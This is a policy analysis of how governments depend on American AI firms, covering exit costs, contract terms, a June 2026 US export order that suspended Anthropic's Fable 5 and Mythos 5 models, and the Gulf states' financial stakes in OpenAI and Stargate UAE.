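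Chavez, who co-wrote the CNAS index, worries that the supply of open models may shrink. Meta's Llama is the most common base for sovereign models, but Meta has judged its new Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form, and Alibaba has signalled that it may also become more closed. Governments would keep the models they have already downloaded, but without new releases they would soon be years behind the leading models instead of months.

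Some countries train their own models from scratch to guard against this. Such models now make up about 40% of the model projects in the index, a new high. CNAS attributes the growth to fear of losing access to foreign suppliers. All of these models are far behind the frontier. About two thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. They can still do particular jobs well. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Switzerland's Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

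Hardware is harder to replace than a model. A government that rents computing from an AI firm's data center loses access to the chips as well as the model when it leaves, so switching to an open-weight model helps mainly if the government has some chips of its own or a contract with a second cloud provider.

### Contract terms that would make leaving cheaper

In the ministry example, the old supplier's willingness to keep working for four more months was worth about $2.3 million. A contract can require the firm to continue the service at the same price for a fixed period after either side ends the agreement, regardless of any dispute between them. OpenAI's published security principles for partner countries do not include this right, and Chile's memorandum leaves the details of any service to later contracts.

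Microsoft and AWS have come closest to guaranteeing access. Meinhardt and colleagues report that both have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. The promise is useful, but the companies could lose. When the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC), Microsoft could not guarantee the ICC's service, and HFS Research says that no clause in the contract let either side contest this. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models created the same problem for far more customers.

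A second supplier protects a ministry whatever the cause of the interruption. Suppose the ministry in the example had already tested another model and was sending it a tenth of all applications. If the main supplier stopped providing service, the ministry might need a week to move the rest. The backlog would be 3,000 applications instead of 48,000, and the overtime would cost $180,000. The ministry would have to pay for integration and training in advance, and these would cost roughly as much as a planned move, excluding the overlap.

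Published agreements allow partner countries to change software suppliers, and Singapore already works with both OpenAI and Google. Switching is harder at data center campuses. Meinhardt and colleagues expect the Stargate sites to run only OpenAI's models. A host country could ask for the right to run other firms' models on part of the site, or to take over some of the chips if OpenAI left.

The ministry should also own whatever it would need to rebuild the service, including the machine-readable rules, the prompts, the records of past decisions and the test cases. The test cases matter most because they let the ministry judge any new model in weeks. OpenAI's terms are detailed about where customers' content is stored, but a file stored in a data centre in Abu Dhabi can still be in a format that no one else can use.

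Audit rights are the rarest rights in these partnerships, and OpenAI's offers to partner countries do not let them look inside its models. A modest audit right would let a ministry run its own tests on every new version of a model and keep using the old one until it was satisfied. This would be a small burden on the firm. It would also make it easier for the country to change supplier, because a ministry that tests its supplier's updates already has most of what it needs to test a competitor's model.

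Governments tend to overlook the price of renewal. American agencies got ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for between 47 cents and a dollar per agency. A month before the deals were due to expire, FedScoop could find no public plan for what would follow. Chile's first stage is free, and its ministries could most easily get a cap on later prices before they sign a contract.

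## Who can cut a partner country off, the firm or Washington

In June 2026, an AI firm had to stop serving its foreign customers because Washington told it to, even though the firm wanted to continue. A ministry's contract can protect it against its supplier but not against such an order. Proponents of the co-optation view mostly treat the firm, rather than its government, as the party that could punish a partner country.

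### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived three days later. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models running.

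The reason was that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and the firm had refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. It said it supported a government power to block unsafe models, but only under a transparent process set out in law.

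On 26 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

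Anthropic made concessions along the way. It trained an extra safeguard that also blocks harmless requests more often, as the company acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It promised the American government expanded early access to its most capable new models, quick warnings about misuse, and computing power for official tests. Partner governments rarely get similar promises. Britain lost access along with everyone else, even though its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

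### How export law reached a chatbot

American export law covers technology as well as goods. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It sent Nvidia such letters about chips for China as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

The order reached people in California because of a separate rule on "deemed exports". If a company reveals controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, showing a controlled design to a Brazilian engineer in San Francisco counts as sending it to Brazil, unless the engineer has permanent residence.

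It is doubtful that a chatbot reveals its technology to its users, who type questions and get answers but never see the model's parameters. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department itself concluded that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law didn't cover it. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to all foreigners, including Canadians and Danes.

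The department could reply that a model's answers leak its technology, because a rival can train its own model on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument a stretch. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department ended the order a week later.

These doubts offer a foreign ministry little protection, since Anthropic obeyed within hours. They may also matter least for the countries with the largest deals. Rozenshtein considers a model's parameters the clearest case of technology that export law can control, and when a firm runs its model in an Emirati data centre, a copy of the parameters has presumably left the United States. Washington may therefore have a stronger legal case for cutting off local inference in Abu Dhabi than for cutting off a ministry that connects to a server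 in Virginia.

### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) call this kind of power weaponized interdependence. They argue that global networks tend to centralise, because people join the network that others already use and because one large hub costs less to run than many small ones. Money and information then pass through a few companies, many of them American. Businesses build these hubs to save money, but the state with legal authority over a hub can use it against other countries.

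A state can use a network's hub to watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or to stop others from using it (the chokepoint effect). To do so, the state needs both jurisdiction over the hub and laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. The United States and its allies could monitor SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, and cut countries off from it, so long as they agreed. The United States could also monitor the internet, but in 2019 it had no domestic institution through which to demand another country's removal.

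In June 2026, export law provided such an institution for AI. *Sovereign by necessity?*, by Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey (2026), describes the export order as the closing of a chokepoint. Customers who used Anthropic's models through other companies' clouds lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic as the supplier.

The theory fits less well in other respects. A hub is powerful because there is no good way around it, but Anthropic's customers could switch to an older Claude model or to GPT-5.5. Washington's real advantage is its authority over nearly all the leading suppliers at once, and in June it used only part of that authority. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after the government merely asked it to, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

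Farrell and Newman also focus mainly on coercion, where one state hurts another to change its behaviour. Washington does not seem to have wanted anything from France or Japan in June. Its quarrel was with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had been fighting since February, and foreign users got caught up in it. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, but a ministry planning its services also has to consider what a future administration could do with the same kind of letter.

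The order's clumsiness may have protected foreigners, because American customers lost the models too and also wanted them back. AI companies and their customers now have a reason to learn who their foreign users are, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, advises customers to start checking. If they learn to identify those users reliably, the next order could let Americans keep access, and foreign governments would have fewer allies in getting it lifted.

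Woodward and Rogoyski expect such orders to drive other countries to build alternatives, as happened with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe could build Galileo once and then maintain it, but Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading AI models grows by a factor of two to three and a half every year. A European model would start to fall behind as soon as its sponsors stopped raising the budget.

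### The CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act of 2018 also gives Washington a legal basis for the panopticon effect. It lets American authorities, with a warrant or similar order, obtain data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. Snow reports in *The myth of AI independence* that French legislators asked Microsoft whether it could guarantee that French citizens' data would not go to the United States without French approval, and the company could not promise this.

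An American company remains subject to American courts even if its data centre is in France, though this doesn't mean that American agencies routinely read French files. Encryption keys that only the customer holds can protect stored files, but they are less help with a chatbot, which normally needs the unencrypted text to answer a question about it.

AI services may also collect more sensitive material than older office software. A ministry's conversations with a chatbot could include draft laws, tax files or negotiating positions. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and in June it promised to tell the American government about significant patterns of misuse. Both are reasonable safety measures, but they also increase the amount of foreign data that American authorities could obtain with a warrant. A government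 preparing a case against its AI supplier would be wise to avoid using that supplier's chatbot for the work.

### What foreign governments said

European politicians reacted within days. Rennolds collected some of their statements in *Wake-up call*. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a nation that depends on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals had been piloting the model. The Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders said he wanted Fable 5 back.

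President Macron had the best chance to press the matter, because France hosted the G7 summit from 15 to 17 June. He welcomed American officials' view that frontier models were dangerous but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, as Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

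Other reactions were milder. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for "intensive co-ordination" with Washington, The National (2026) reported. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, praised American efforts to make AI firms act responsibly. The EU accepted that serious risks could justify controls but argued that the controls should not discriminate against trusted partners, according to Euronews (2026).

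*Dependence Day?*, a note published on 15 June 2026 by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, treats the suspension as the arrival of a long-feared kill switch and mentions two smaller precedents. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Both cutoffs, like the one in June, stemmed from action by the American government. The note gives no example of a firm cutting off a country over a dispute of its own.

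The council wants European governments to favour European suppliers when they buy technology. It also concludes that having data and computing power in France might help in negotiations with Washington but would not prevent a cut-off. Governments that are paying for local data centres partly as protection against foreign interference should take the second point seriously.

### What they did

At the summit, G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to restricted American models. Macron expected progress within weeks. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Nine days later, Lutnick's letter used the term "trusted partners", but Anthropic then reconnected only American organisations to Mythos 5. Anthropic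 was still negotiating access for the foreign members of its cybersecurity programme when it announced Fable 5's return.

Macron promised more money for French AI as a kind of insurance. The European Commission had released the EU's large technology sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before the shutdown, so the package was not a response to it. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the package targets €422 billion of investment without specifying exactly where the money will come from. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. In July, the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, one of the package's two main laws, still had to be negotiated with the European Parliament and national governments, according to Respublica's *Fable Follies Sharpen Europe's Sovereignty Conundrum*.

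It is therefore hard to name a spending or procurement decision that the suspension clearly caused. Some governments then moved closer to Washington. The EU joined the American-led Pax Silica in late June, around the time the order ended. In November Chile and Abu Dhabi signed agreements with OpenAI, and Qatar signed one with the Commerce Department. Talks on some of these may have begun before June, and the Gulf states need American approval for their chips in any case. Few partner governments seem to have been frightened enough to leave their partnerships. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, claims that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, which may be true of companies.

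One reason is that they have no better alternative. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to building its own frontier models. They recommend cheaper precautions, including a second supplier, preferably from a different producer country, and an open-weight fallback. Enough domestic computing power for a government's most sensitive work might cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Kimi K3's developer recommends running the model on at least 64 AI chips.

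A presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly directs Washington's own national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

### If the power belongs to Washington

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, considers it settled that the US government, not the companies, will decide whether a model is too dangerous. Anthropic complied with the government even though it lost its best product, which it had just released to hundreds of millions of people, over a finding it thought trivial. A partner country may still worry that a firm will raise prices or delay new models, but the firm's home state holds the power to cut the country off overnight, against everyone's commercial interest.

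Firms also have some leverage over Washington. Rozenshtein points out that the government wanted a quick settlement too, since a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the leading firms earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which makes cutting off foreign customers costly. These pressures probably make long suspensions less likely, though they didn't prevent a short one.

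The example in the co-optation case set H, the harm from home-state retaliation, at $150 million, counting only measures such as tariffs and chip restrictions. After June, H should also include the chance of losing AI services, which matters more as a country uses more of them. A second American supplier would not protect the country, because Washington could order OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to stop at the same time.

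If the government can leave its supplier in an orderly way, restraining the firm costs $267 million in total, and the expected gain is $300 million. But if the government sees a 10% chance that Washington would respond by cutting off every American model at once, and that loss would cost another $400 million, H rises by $40 million and the government no longer acts. Good contract terms with the supplier would not free the government to act in this case, though a tested open-weight model on its own chips might.

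But H also depends on what Washington thinks of the firm. In June the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order against Anthropic. A foreign government that fined Anthropic that week would have had little reason to expect tariffs in return. If H were zero, the total cost in the original example would fall from $350 million to $200 million, and the government would act despite its deal. By contrast, Washington supports some of OpenAI's foreign partnerships as American exports. Foreign governments may therefore find it safest to restrain the firms that Washington already dislikes, even if other firms need restraining more.

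### If partner governments side with the firm

For a few days in June, Macron and Anthropic both wanted Washington to allow European access to the firm's models. Macron had discussed options with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and planned to push for that access, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Leicht's proposal to trade computing power for access relies on a similar alliance.

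This is a little worrying for anyone who hopes that foreign governments will act as a check on AI firms. A state had restricted a frontier model because of a safety concern, and the main demand from abroad was to get the model back. The foreign leaders may have been right to ask for this. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the White House to lift the order. But these governments would have wanted access just as much if the danger had been greater, and the letter to Anthropic gave no details of the concern for them to check.

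A government in this position might come to see the firm as insurance against losing American AI. Suppose the loss would cost it $600 million, and the firm's lobbying cuts the yearly chance of this from 10% to 5%. The firm's goodwill is then worth $30 million a year to the government, which puts that at risk if it restrains the firm.

Anthropic gave its partner countries little protection in June. It failed to persuade the officials who issued the order, and it got its models back by offering Washington a new safeguard and more access. Foreign governments had no publicly known part in that settlement. A firm on better terms with the White House might protect its partners more effectively. The episode didn't test whether hosting a large campus helps protect a country, because the Stargate sites belong to OpenAI's programme.

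The evidence that Washington can overrule a firm is much stronger than the evidence that a firm can shield its partners from Washington. A partner government would do better to reduce H directly. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that governments negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access fails. Such terms would make a government less reliant on the firm's goodwill, but Washington would probably want something in return, as it did from the UAE.

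## What stake the Gulf states hold in American AI firms

The UAE has closer ties to American AI firms than any other partner government, so it is the best case for estimating S, the loss a government would suffer if the firm did badly, from real figures. Several of those figures are secret, so the estimate is rough.

### Who builds, runs and uses Stargate UAE

In May 2025 President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the launch of a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile site with nuclear, solar and gas power. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster of AI chips. It will cost $30 billion, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. *The Gulf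 states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) gives the same figure for the entire campus, which looks far too low for five times the capacity of Stargate UAE.

G42, the Emirati AI company, is building the campus, and several American companies will help to run it. Its partners in Stargate UAE are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The Emirati side will presumably own the buildings, but it is less clear who will own all the chips. The American and Emirati governments have reserved the computing power for the big American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers, so Emirati ministries and businesses will mostly use the chips as customers of those providers. Larry Ellison of Oracle claims that the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. It could also serve the area within 2,000 miles, where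 nearly half the world's population lives.

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the brother of the UAE's president, controls G42. He is the country's national security adviser and the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, and he chairs MGX, a state-backed investment firm that owns shares in several American AI developers. He spoke at the launch as chairman of Abu Dhabi's council for AI and advanced technology. Because he is involved in the campus, the shares and the policy, he would feel the losses himself if he restrained OpenAI, whereas an official in most countries would have to persuade colleagues elsewhere in government to accept them.

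The first 200 megawatts are due in 2026 but do not seem to be running yet. Hancock reports that the first Nvidia chips for the campus reached the UAE in May. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) still gave a start date for the first phase of before the end of the year. A press release of 17 November in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) described the first 200 megawatts as "supposed to be live this year". OpenAI already runs some models on chips in the UAE, so it must be using other data centres there or an early part of this one.

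Running the full 5-gigawatt campus around the clock would take about 44 terawatt-hours a year, a heavy load for a country of about 11 million people. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) puts this at a quarter of the country's current electricity demand.

### What the UAE gave in return

According to Reuters, the UAE's side of the deal was to cut its AI ties with China, which G42 had begun doing in 2023, and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. OpenAI calls the result "dual investments", one in each country. OpenAI has not published the size of the Emirati share in the American sites, which leaves a serious gap in any estimate of S. The UAE had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States across all industries.

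In exchange, the UAE wanted chips, and its supply still depends on Washington. In July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the country into Country Group A:5, which gets the most favourable treatment under American export rules. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) gives the Emirati government and approved companies access to advanced chips without a licence for each export. Under the rule, this should happen "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", which suggests that American data centres would come first if chips ran short.

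The rule widens the exceptions to licensing but leaves the licensing system in place, and a company can use the exceptions only if the Commerce Department has approved it by name. The National Law Review (2026) makes this point in correcting some news reports that the UAE could now buy chips freely. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's guide, also describes a system that approves entities individually.

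A company in the UAE, either Emirati or a subsidiary of an American firm, asks the department's Bureau of Industry and Security to add it to a list. Once it is listed, its suppliers can ship chips to it without waiting for a licence, but they must still check who the buyer is, what the chips are for and whether sanctions apply, and keep records. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) sets out these duties.

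Because the list names individual companies, Washington could presumably drop one Emirati company and leave the rest of the country's trade alone, which would be easier to justify than punishing the whole UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security also gave reasons for the upgrade that had little to do with AI, citing the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The UAE could likewise lose its easier access to chips over a dispute unrelated to AI. In the model, this risk is part of H, home-state retaliation, which may be larger than S for the UAE.

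Other Gulf states are in a similar position. Qatar's agreement of November 2026 caps the chips that Washington will authorise, and Saudi Arabia also needs American approval for the Nvidia chips it wants.

### The campus after the Iranian attacks

The war that began in February 2026 has changed the plans. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and in March it damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September. In April, the Iranian armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

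Six people told Reuters the UAE was quietly revising the project. Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country to replace the single campus. Officials are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive systems, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and northeast. The first phase should go ahead at the original site with some extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the details. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take.

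State-backed Emirati companies took steps to protect their workers at the height of the war and kept building, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026).

The redesign will probably increase the UAE's stake in the project, because the government is likely to pay for the concrete and interceptors and will be reluctant to leave a building empty after defending it against missiles. It could also make the UAE less dependent on any one tenant, because separate sites are easier to let to separate companies. But the war has weakened the UAE's bargaining position. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, called it an "economic earthquake" for states that had sold themselves as safe havens. AI firms can now ask for better terms to compensate for the danger, and the UAE, which relies on American forces for part of its defence, has another reason to avoid a dispute with Washington.

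### The agreements of 2 November 2026

Sam Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November in front of the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed. *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (Gulf News, 2026) carries the state news agency WAM's text, which gives the main terms.

The best known is the permit-checking project, led by the Department of Government Enablement. Its pilot already helps officials at the emirate's agriculture and food safety authority with food imports. The pilot now covers a small part of the government's work. If it spreads to other departments, it will mostly add to D, the harm from losing the service.

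A second agreement brings OpenAI's models into ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company. ADNOC wants to use them across its operations and in investment and commercial decisions, and will run them on chips inside the UAE. Oil revenue matters far more to Abu Dhabi than food permits do, so a failure here could do the most damage. It is unclear from the announcement how much of ADNOC's work would stop if the models did. A week without software that helps run a gas plant would be harder to manage than a week without a tool that helps analysts write reports.

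The third agreement is with Mubadala, the emirate's sovereign wealth fund, which will use OpenAI's models to analyse investments, find opportunities and assess risks. Mubadala is a founding backer of MGX, which owns shares in OpenAI and its competitors. A part-owner of several AI developers will therefore use one developer's product to help choose its investments. This may be acceptable if the fund keeps its data separate and its analysts check the output, but a fund weighing an investment in Anthropic would be wise to use a different model for that analysis.

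Under the fourth agreement, OpenAI and Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, will work together for five years to spread OpenAI's models in government, business and education. Inception42 contributes consultants and experience of building AI systems. This agreement may matter more for S than the other three. If Inception42 earns fees each time an Emirati organisation adopts the models, a company under Sheikh Tahnoun's control loses income whenever OpenAI loses a customer. Neither the fee terms nor any clause barring Inception42 from selling rival models is public. If it can sell them, it would keep much of this income after a break with OpenAI.

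### OpenAI's search for Gulf money

In the same weeks, OpenAI was asking Emirati funds for billions of dollars. In September it had set out to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of as much as $1.5 trillion. In early October, Emirati funds were discussing a joint investment of up to $10 billion, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), which summarized Bloomberg's reporting. Some investors thought the valuation too high, and by late October OpenAI had lowered it to $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company was also negotiating for more computing capacity from the UAE.

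Four days after the ceremony in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI received the first $11 billion of its new funding round. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports that two investors told Reuters MGX and SoftBank had taken part. In a Chinese news item from the same day, *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*, TMTPost expected the Emirati group to be the largest investor, with several billion dollars, and SoftBank and the American fund Coatue to invest a few hundred million each.

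No public evidence shows that either the four agreements or the investment was made in exchange for the other, though the timing suggests a link. Abu Dhabi had wanted an "AI-native" government for years, and MGX had already invested in OpenAI several times without a signing ceremony. But the two sets of talks involved some of the same people, and it would be strange if neither side had mentioned the other negotiation.

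### Known shareholdings

Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after the launch of ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). It founded the firm in 2024 with Mubadala and G42 as the main backers. Mubadala has also invested directly. In March 2024 one of its companies, ATIC Third International Investment, bought about $500 million of the Anthropic shares held by the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, more than any other buyer. The table lists the main investments that Gulf state funds and state-backed companies have made since then in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI.

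| Investor | Firm | Date | Whole round | Investor's own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (UAE) | OpenAI | 2025, at a $300 billion valuation | Not listed here | Not public |
| MGX | OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion | Not public |
| MGX and other UAE funds | OpenAI | November 2026 | $11 billion so far | Reportedly several billion dollars |
| MGX | Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion | Reportedly hundreds of millions of dollars |
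| MGX | Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | Not public |
| MGX | xAI | Early 2026 | $20 billion | Not public |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | February 2026 | $20 billion | $3 billion |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | 2025 | $13 billion | Not public |
| Qatar Investment Authority | xAI | December 2024 | Not listed here | Not public |
| Oman Investment Authority | xAI | December 2024 | Not listed here | Not public |

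MGX co-led OpenAI's March round, which MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Doubles Down on AI* counts as its fifth follow-on investment in the company. EnterpriseAM reports that MGX also co-led Anthropic's February round, which made it a backer of all three rivals. The estimate of MGX's contribution to the Anthropic round comes from Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026), which described talks a few days before the deal, so the final figure may differ.

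Humain's investment is the only one in the table with an exact sum. Humain, a company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, PIF, said that its $3 billion made it a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI. Shortly afterwards xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and Humain's stake became SpaceX shares. SpaceX was preparing to list at a value of $1.77 trillion, so Humain now owns a very small part of it, and much of SpaceX's value comes from rockets and satellites.

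Humain also plans to build more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity in Saudi Arabia, and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from foreign and local investors for data centres there. Saudi Arabia is therefore tied financially to Musk's company and to the general demand for computing, and much less to OpenAI.

### What one holding could lose

The November investment in OpenAI is the easiest to work through because the price is known. The investment's size is not public, so the table below uses both $5 billion, which is one reading of "several billion dollars", and $10 billion, the most that the Emirati funds reportedly discussed. The calculation assumes that the round raises $20 billion in total, which values OpenAI at $1.27 trillion including the new money.

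The fund percentages are based on the $49 billion in MGX's Fund I. *Abu Dhabi's MGX, backer of Anthropic and OpenAI* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that MGX closed this fund in July 2026, above its $45 billion target. The percentages are upper limits because several Emirati funds are investing together, so MGX will probably pay only part of each amount, and it may not take all of its share from Fund I.

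| | If the group invests $5 billion | If it invests $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Share of a $49 billion fund | 10% | 20% |
| Loss if OpenAI's value falls by a fifth | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Loss as a share of the fund | 2% | 4% |

The holding is large for the fund, though tiny for OpenAI. But an investment fund can survive a 4% loss in an ordinary year, and investors outside the UAE would bear some of it, because MGX raised part of the money in North America, Asia and Europe.

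Older shares may add more to the risk than new ones. Suppose MGX bought $1 billion of shares when OpenAI was worth $300 billion. Those shares would have been worth about $3.6 billion at the November price, allowing for the new shares OpenAI sold in March 2026 but ignoring any other share issues. A fall of a fifth would wipe out about $700 million. MGX would still have a large profit, but fund managers tend to feel a loss from the latest peak keenly.

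The campus is a further stake. At $30 billion per gigawatt, its first 200 megawatts cost about $6 billion. If a dispute with OpenAI left that capacity unused for a year, and it lost a quarter of its value as the chips aged, the loss would be $1.5 billion. The loss would be smaller if another company moved in, which seems likely while computing power is scarce, although the new tenant would need to be an American cloud company or have approval.

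Together with the $2 billion on the shares, this puts S at about $3.5 billion for a restriction severe enough to cut OpenAI's value by a fifth. With the 30% chance of success from the earlier example, restraining the firm would have to be worth almost $12 billion to the UAE to cover S. The Emirati economy produces well over $500 billion a year, so the state could afford the loss, but it would need a strong reason to accept it.

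Milder restrictions would cost the UAE far less. In the earlier example, outside testing costs a firm $400 million in delayed sales. Even if OpenAI's value fell by that full amount, the owner of 0.8% of the company would lose about $3 million, a negligible sum for a fund of this size. The shares therefore give the UAE a strong reason to oppose anything that would seriously slow the company down, but almost no reason to oppose a modest safety rule, unless investors take that rule as a sign of harsher ones to come.

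### Voting rights

A holding of less than 1% gives an investor almost no influence over a shareholder vote. Gulf funds have even less influence over these firms than holdings of that size would normally give them, because ordinary shareholders do not control the boards. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints its directors, and an independent trust elects most of Anthropic's. A lead investor can sometimes negotiate regular information or a chance to put its views to management, but that is far less than the power to block a release.

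So the shares add to what the UAE could lose without adding much to p, its chance of changing the firm's behaviour, which fits the co-optation view better than the leverage view. The events of June 2026 also fit the co-optation view better. MGX had joined Anthropic's funding round only weeks before Washington suspended foreign access to the company's newest models, and Qatar's fund was also a shareholder. Neither country is known to have regained access earlier because of its stake.

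Gulf states may also have to accept little voting power to be allowed to invest at all. The US government would probably object if a foreign government gained a say in how an American developer handles its models, particularly a government that bought Chinese equipment until recently.

### Whether the fund depends on the firm or the firm on the fund

On one reading, these holdings make the fund dependent on OpenAI. If a tenth or a fifth of its money is in OpenAI, its managers want the firm to do well, and they report to a man who helps to set AI policy. Because OpenAI is not yet listed, selling several billion dollars' worth of its shares also takes time and usually requires a discount. Selling will become easier if OpenAI goes public in 2027, as it plans. MGX's shares in Anthropic are already becoming easier to sell, since Anthropic went public on 19 November.

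A second interpretation is that the firm depends on the fund. OpenAI has promised more than $665 billion for chips and data centres, which it cannot pay for out of its sales (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). When other investors balked at the price in October, the Emirati group stayed and became the round's largest backer. If it supplied $5 billion, that would be nearly half of the first $11 billion. Unlike a pension fund, the people behind the group can also offer land, power and computing capacity.

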